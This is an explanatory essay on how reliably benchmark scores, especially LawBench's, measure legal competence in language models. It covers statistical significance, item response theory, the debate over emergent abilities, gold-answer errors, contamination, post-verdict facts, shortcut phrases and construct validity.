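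Even very large tests can't reliably separate models with close scores. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models, each based on 14,042 questions. After a correction for the 36 possible comparisons between models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. The largest of these three was 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so had to ignore the correlation between models. Results for each question might have shown fewer non-significant gaps. LawBench's 21 models allow 210 comparisons, and each of its tasks has far fewer than 14,042 questions.

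The overall LawBench average is more precise, since it is based on about 10,000 questions. Qwen's 3.9-point lead over GPT-4 is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but it could be explained by the choice of tasks. Qwen's advantage varies from +22 to −22 points across the 20 tasks, and if those tasks are treated as a random sample of legal work, the average advantage has a standard error of 2.7 points. Another 20 tasks could quite easily have put GPT-4 ahead. This is only a rough guide, because Fei and colleagues did not choose their tasks at random, but it suggests that adding tasks would settle the ranking better than adding questions to each task.

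### What item-level analysis needs

Stanford AIMS Lab's database includes 2,995 questions from only six of LawBench's 20 tasks: the five single-label tasks and the criminal damages task. The lab excludes the other 14 because their metrics give fractional scores and Fei and colleagues define no threshold above which an answer counts as right. The database therefore omits all of LawBench's multi-label, extraction and generation tasks, as well as both prison-term tasks.

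Right-or-wrong results are useful because they allow item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes the basic version, the Rasch model. It needs a table with a 1 or 0 for each language model on each question, and estimates one number for each model's overall performance (θ) and one for each question's easiness (β):

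probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + β))

A model with ability θ = 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with easiness β = 1 and a 27% chance on a harder one with β = −2. A common extension adds each question's discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If strong models do worse on a question than weak ones, a benchmark builder should check whether the gold answer is wrong.

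A single θ per model is too simple if models have different strengths, as Qwen and GPT-4 do. LSIRM, the method in the paper's title, also represents models and questions as points in a shared space. For given values of θ and β, a model is more likely to answer a question correctly if their points are closer together.

Miller's method for comparing two language models has looser requirements than the Rasch model. It needs only a score for each item, and that score can be a fraction. Anyone could compute such scores from the published replies for ROUGE-L or log distance, but not for a metric that pools all items, such as micro-F1.

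The lab could have set its own thresholds, for example by counting a list of stolen goods as correct if its soft F1 is at least 0.8. But then a list scoring 0.79 would count the same as an empty one, and a model could improve for a long time without gaining a point, then gain many at once.

### All-or-nothing metrics and sudden progress

The same effect is central to a dispute about emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the suddenness often comes from the metric.

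Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰, while the average number of wrong tokens is 10 × (1 − p).

| Chance of getting each token right | Average wrong tokens | Exact match | Right answers out of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 0 or 1 |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% | 3 |
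| 70% | 3 | 2.8% | 14 |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% | 54 |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% | 174 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 500 |

Each row represents an equal improvement in the model, and the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Exact match stays near zero for the first three rows and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look sharper, because a model with a true score of 0.1% will usually get nothing right in 500 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in a real answer are not independent, but they found that an approximation treating them as independent matched the published curves well.

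"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden gains in ability come from the choice of metric. On arithmetic, with four GPT-3 models of different sizes, exact match jumped for the largest models, while the number of edits needed to correct the answer fell smoothly as model size increased. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The paper also examines BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks in which other researchers had identified emergent abilities. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives a point only if the correct option is the most probable.

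*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many stages of training on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark, and plotted their scores against the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then rose. The same happened with continuous metrics, such as the probability the model gave to the correct option, so marking answers right or wrong can't be the only cause of the jump in these tests.

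*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) agrees that a jump in accuracy alone proves little, but reports that continuous measurements show discontinuous behaviour in small models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. These results suggest that exact match exaggerates many jumps but does not explain all of them, so a sudden rise under an all-or-nothing metric needs checking with a continuous one.

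Exact match can still be the right metric. Suppose a hospital can import a patient record only if all ten fields are correct. A model that gets each field right 70% of the time is useless to the hospital, and one at 90% still fails on about two records in three. The model's usefulness to the hospital does rise suddenly as its accuracy on each field approaches 100%. The score for single fields is better for predicting when models will be good enough, because it improves years before models start to get complete records right.

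## What a score says about professional competence

A small standard error means that a model would probably score about the same on other questions of the same kind. It doesn't mean that such questions can show whether the model can do a lawyer's or a doctor's work. The step from "scores well on these items" to "can do this work" rests on four premises:

1. The gold answers are right.
2. The items are new to the model.
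3. The items represent the work.
4. The format does not supply the hard part of the task.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers also study abilities they can't observe directly. If one of the four premises fails badly, adding more questions of the same kind won't help.

### Errors in the gold answers

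LawBench's consultation task takes its gold answers from a legal advice website. In *From Query to Counsel*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model flag possible mistakes in them, and legal professionals then reviewed the results line by line. They found legal or factual errors in 340 of the 500 answers. One gold answer wrongly stated that every owner in a building must sign the contract with the property manager. Another was supposed to be about recovering real estate but discussed an unrelated payment default.

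The 68% figure probably overstates the problem. Some of the published corrections only add a missing statute or a fuller explanation, and Lu and colleagues used the corrected answers to test their own system. But even if only a quarter of the 340 answers were plainly wrong, that would be 85 questions, or 17% of the task. On those questions, a model can raise its ROUGE-L score by repeating the error.

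A correct gold answer can also become wrong when the law changes. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), a paper on a Chinese legal model, removed 38 of the 500 items in LawBench's article recitation task because of evident annotation errors. It then added the date September 2023 to the remaining prompts because some statutes had changed since. Without that date, a model could lose points for reciting the current law.

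Older models helped produce the gold answers for some medical benchmarks. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can compute clinical scores from patient notes. According to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), GPT-3.5 chose the calculator for each patient, GPT-4 extracted the values, and a script computed the answer. If GPT-4 misread a note, a newer model that reads it correctly will usually be marked wrong.

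In judgment prediction, the gold answer is the court's decision, but courts make mistakes. If a court applied the wrong article of law, the benchmark gives a point to a model that makes the same mistake. This is reasonable for a test of forecasting, but not for a test of legal knowledge. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,700 annotated decisions to test whether models can detect and correct errors in judgments.

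Even a few errors in the gold answers matter when models score near the top. If 5% of the gold answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that scores 97% must have reproduced some of the errors.

### Questions on which experts disagree

Experts may disagree even when none of them is mistaken. For *LAMUS* (2026), annotators labelled sentences from US court decisions as fact, issue, rule, analysis or other, and some sentences plausibly fit more than one category. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), pairs of law students sorted the errors in 480 model outputs about Vietnamese law into nine categories. Their kappa was 0.72, which is good agreement, but they still had to settle many differences in a group session. The final labels do not show which answers they disagreed on.

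Benchmark builders handle disagreement in several ways. The LAMUS team had a model flag doubtful labels for people to recheck. This saves time but can miss errors that the model shares with the annotators. For *TriBench-Ko* (2026), three Korean attorneys reviewed every item, and the team dropped those the attorneys could not agree on. The remaining 1,414 true/false items have more reliable gold answers but cannot show how a model handles a contested question.

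*Validate Your Authority* (2026) keeps questions that have more than one acceptable answer. Models classify how a later court treated an earlier decision, and an answer counts as correct if it matches any label that a legal expert considered acceptable. Where the expert had corrected a commercial database's label, for example from "Criticized by" to "Not Followed", only the corrected label counts. This seems the fairest solution for law, although accepting several labels also makes it easier to guess correctly.

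### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test items or closely related material. The suspected case in LawBench is Fuzi-Mingcha, a small legal model that scored 97.6 on reading comprehension, 31 points above the next-best model in the main table.

The score is suspicious because it implies that Fuzi-Mingcha's replies were only about 5% longer than the gold answers, while Qwen's were about twice as long. Fuzi-Mingcha must therefore have matched the annotators' wording almost exactly. Fei and colleagues suggest that its developers trained it on related tasks, or possibly on the test data itself. Training on similar questions could have taught it how long the answers should be without showing it any of the test answers. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by giving the model new questions in the same style about recent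 judgments.

Fuzi-Mingcha's overall score is 33.0. If it had scored 40.5 on reading comprehension, which is the average for the other two legal models in the main table, its overall score would have been 30.2, below Wisdom-Interrogatory's 31.4.

The problem also occurs outside law. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests contamination.

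Court judgments are especially hard to keep out of training data because many are public. The training data may also include later commentary on a case. Removing the verdict from the prompt does not help if the model memorized it during training.

The CAIL2018 organisers avoided this problem in their final test by collecting the documents after contestants had confirmed their final models (Zhong et al.). LawBench took its article, charge and prison-term items from CAIL2018 about five years later, so developers had plenty of time to include the data in training.

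Bean and colleagues recommend checking for contamination, keeping some items secret, and adding a canary string to the published files. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to filter the files out of their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen the files.

Keeping test items secret prevents outsiders from checking the gold answers. Lu and colleagues could find the errors in LawBench's consultation task only because the answers were public. A benchmark builder could publish part of the test and keep the rest secret, then compare a model's scores on the two parts.

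### Facts written after the verdict

A court has to establish what happened before it can apply the law. In Chen's case, the judgment states that Chen forced the back door of the shop. Before the trial, Chen's lawyer might have had only a blurred video, a guard's statement and Chen's claim that the door was open. A model given the judgment's account of the facts doesn't have to decide whom to believe.

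Most judgment prediction datasets have this weakness. Zhong and colleagues, for example, extracted the facts and outcomes in CAIL2018 from the same published judgments. Judges may also leave out facts that turned out not to matter and emphasise those that support the decision.

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols distinguish three tasks that researchers often call prediction:

| Task | What the model reads | Example |
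| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome identification | A judgment that includes the decision | Find the charges of which the court convicted Chen |
| Outcome-based categorisation | Part of a judgment, without the decision | Infer the charges from the court's account of the facts |
| Outcome forecasting | Documents from before the decision | Predict the charges from the evidence before trial |

Only forecasting would help Chen's lawyer before the trial, but LawBench's article, charge and prison-term tasks are categorisation. According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), many of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed performed only identification, because their input included the verdict.

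*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) compared categorisation and forecasting on the same cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court publishes summaries of some pending applications, often years before it decides them. These summaries describe the events as the applicant reported them, whereas the facts in the final judgment also include the state's side. Forecasting from the summaries was much harder than categorising from the final judgments. Part of the difference may come from this missing information rather than from hints about the outcome in the judgments.

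Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, measured how much the court's facts helped language models predict the outcomes of 657 Chinese civil cases. The models predicted whether the court had fully supported, partly supported or rejected each of the plaintiff's claims. They worked from the parties' evidence, facts they had first predicted from it, or the facts the court had established.

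| Model | Evidence | Predicted facts | Court's facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.1% | 48.1% | 49.5% |
| Law-Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 30.1% | 33.1% |

A program that always answered "fully supported" would score 38.7%, more than Law-Llama scored in any column. GPT-4o beat this program by 12 points when given the evidence and by 17 when given the court's facts, so almost a third of the larger lead came from the court's work. The true gap between forecasting and categorisation may be wider, because Liu and colleagues also took the descriptions of the evidence from the judgments.

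In one case, a landlord and a restaurant owner disagreed about when the restaurant had moved out. The tenant's evidence gave the date as 31 May, but the court found that the tenant had stayed until at least 7 July and owed rent for June. A model given this finding only has to apply the lease, whereas a lawyer advising either side before the hearing has to judge how convincing the messages and the closure request will be.

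Sometimes a judgment's wording reveals the result more directly. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. They trained a simple classifier to predict each claim's result from three-word phrases in short case summaries and claim descriptions. A language model picked out 200 of the 5,000 phrases, such as "claimant failed to", as likely to reveal the result. The table shows the effect of these phrases on macro-F1.

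| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Trained and tested with all phrases | 62.3 |
| Trained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Trained with all phrases, tested without the 200 | 60.9 |
| Trained only on the 200 phrases | 56.1 |

The 200 phrases were enough for a fairly good score, but the classifier scored only slightly lower when it was trained without them. Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use published judgments if they check for such phrases.

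However, the list of phrases is unreliable. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time about which ones revealed the result. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", probably comes from the name of a common claim about unpaid wages, which the claimant would know before the hearing. Some of the 200 phrases may therefore be legitimate evidence, and other phrases that reveal the result may remain in the text. Deleting phrases also cannot restore facts that the tribunal left out.

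Two law experts given the same summaries scored about 51, lower than the classifier. This is weak evidence that the classifier is better at legal forecasting, because the summaries averaged only about 80 tokens. An employment lawyer would normally ask for the contract, the letters and the other side's account before giving a view.

### What the question supplies

A test item can also omit part of a task by giving the model the result of an earlier step, as LawBench prompts often do.

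| LawBench task | What the prompt supplies | What a professional may have to do first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charges | The number of the applicable article | Find the article |
| Prison term | The article and the charge | Find the article and determine the charge |
| Marital disputes | 20 types of dispute | Work out which issues could arise |
| Named entities | The types of detail to extract | Decide which details matter |
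| Trigger words | The events in the sentence | Recognise the events |

Separate scores for each step can make the whole process look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model finds the right article of law 80% of the time, the right charge 80% of the time when it has the right article, and a reasonable prison term 80% of the time when it has both. It gets all three right in about 51% of cases (0.8³). A benchmark that supplies the correct article and charge to the later steps would report 80% for each step.

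Work that professionals have already done can improve a system's predictions. Medvedeva and colleagues describe an experiment in which Branting and colleagues tried to predict whether a US bar association would investigate a complaint about an attorney. Their best system had a weighted F1 of 0.52 when it used only the text of the complaint. The best result rose to 0.70 with the allegation codes that intake staff had assigned to identify the kind of misconduct alleged.

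A fixed list of labels can also hide a professional's choices. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) points out that lawyers decide which articles of the law to invoke, but the usual prediction task records only whether the court found a violation of each article. The label "no violation" therefore covers both articles the lawyer never invoked and those invoked unsuccessfully. A model can learn to predict these labels without learning which claims are worth making.

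Giving the model a list of possible answers is realistic if its eventual users will have one too, as in hospital triage. But a company checking a contract for anything unusual cannot list every possibility in advance, so it would learn more from a test that asks an open question and scores the answer with a rubric.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark builders address such problems. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its metrics and its claims.

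The table shows how common the main answer formats and metrics were. A benchmark can use several.

| | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Answer format** | | |
| Free response | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
| Short free response | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Structured output, such as JSON | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| **Metric** | | |
| Exact matching | 81.3% | 40.7% |
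| Partial credit for a near match | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Model judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Many more benchmarks ask for free responses than use model judges or human ratings. At least 16% of the benchmarks must therefore score free responses by other methods, and this minimum is higher if any benchmarks use both model judges and human ratings. Other methods are reasonable for a maths answer or a computer program, but not for a letter of advice.

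Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and some of that evidence was just an argument that the tasks were realistic. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently examined a sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was only 0.52 on a measure similar to kappa. The review also leaves out benchmarks from specialist journals and many from companies, so the percentages may be different for legal and medical benchmarks as a group.

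Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The table applies them to LawBench, which follows some of them better than others.

| Recommendation | LawBench |
| --- | --- |
| Define the ability | Defines three levels of legal knowledge |
| Measure only that ability | Reports abstentions, but answer layout still affects scores |
| Choose representative items | Samples mostly from existing datasets |
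| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Warns of possible leakage |
| Prepare for contamination | Leaves better prevention to future work |
| Use statistics to compare models | Gives no error bars in its main results |
| Analyse errors | Compares the leading models' mistakes on several tasks |
| Justify validity | Explains the practical purpose of most tasks |

### Predicting real work

The most direct test of validity would compare benchmark scores with performance on whole professional tasks. Researchers could give a set of models the same closed questions and the same complete case files, then have lawyers grade the resulting work without knowing which model produced it. The models would need to be similar in strength, because almost any test can separate a very weak model from a very strong one. Researchers would also need more than ten models, because with only ten, a correlation of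 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89.

Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of the papers in their review compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, though such a comparison can be much less demanding than this experiment. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that exam questions and prediction accuracy are not enough to judge how a model will perform in legal practice. They point out that a lawyer also needs sound reasoning and real citations, and that members of the public often describe their problems vaguely and cannot check the advice they receive.

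*PoliLegalLM* offers a little evidence on how LawBench scores relate to performance on real material. Its developers tested four versions of one model on LawBench and on 2,000 items from sources such as government hotlines and police incident reports.

| Version | LawBench | Items from real services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 54.0 | 78.1 |
| With fine-tuning | 60.6 | 84.5 |
| With extra training on legal texts before fine-tuning | 60.9 | 86.9 |
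| With reinforcement learning as well | 61.0 | 87.4 |

Fine-tuning raised both the LawBench score and the score on real items by more than six points. The later training raised the score on real items by another 2.9 points, removing almost a fifth of the remaining errors, but raised the LawBench score by only 0.3 points.

These results are weak evidence about professional work in general. All four versions come from the same model, and the developers have not released the real items, so no one else can check the results. The items use real text and ask the model to classify events, summarise them, extract key information or assess risk, but none requires it to handle a case from beginning to end.

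### When a narrow score is enough

Many of these objections are much weaker when a score is used only to support claims about what the test measures. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of primary-school maths, despite its contamination. They object mainly when people treat the score as a measure of general logical reasoning. Similarly, a model that categorises published judgments accurately can help researchers study how courts decide, even if it cannot forecast a pending case.

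A narrow score can also be more useful than a broad one to someone buying a model. If a legal advice service wants to sort inquiries into 20 topics, the model's accuracy on that task is more relevant than how well it writes an essay about contract law. The service still has to consider the consequences of mistakes. Sending a question to the wrong adviser may waste a few minutes, but Hu and colleagues warn that a court that misclassifies a new case may put it through the wrong procedure and harm the parties' rights.

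The mix of items must match as well. LawBench's topic task has 25 questions on each of 20 topics, but a real service might receive most of its questions on one topic. Suppose a model correctly recognises 80% of the questions on employment and 40% of those on each of the other 19 topics. Its score on LawBench would be

(80 + 19 × 40) / 20 = 42%

If 60% of the service's inquiries are about employment, the same model would get

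0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64%

of them right. The benchmark would make the model look much worse than it is for this service, and a model that was weak on employment could look much better than it is. The service can correct for this by weighting the score on each topic by its share of inquiries. It would learn more by testing the model on a few hundred of its own recent inquiries, which would also be less likely to appear in the model's training data.
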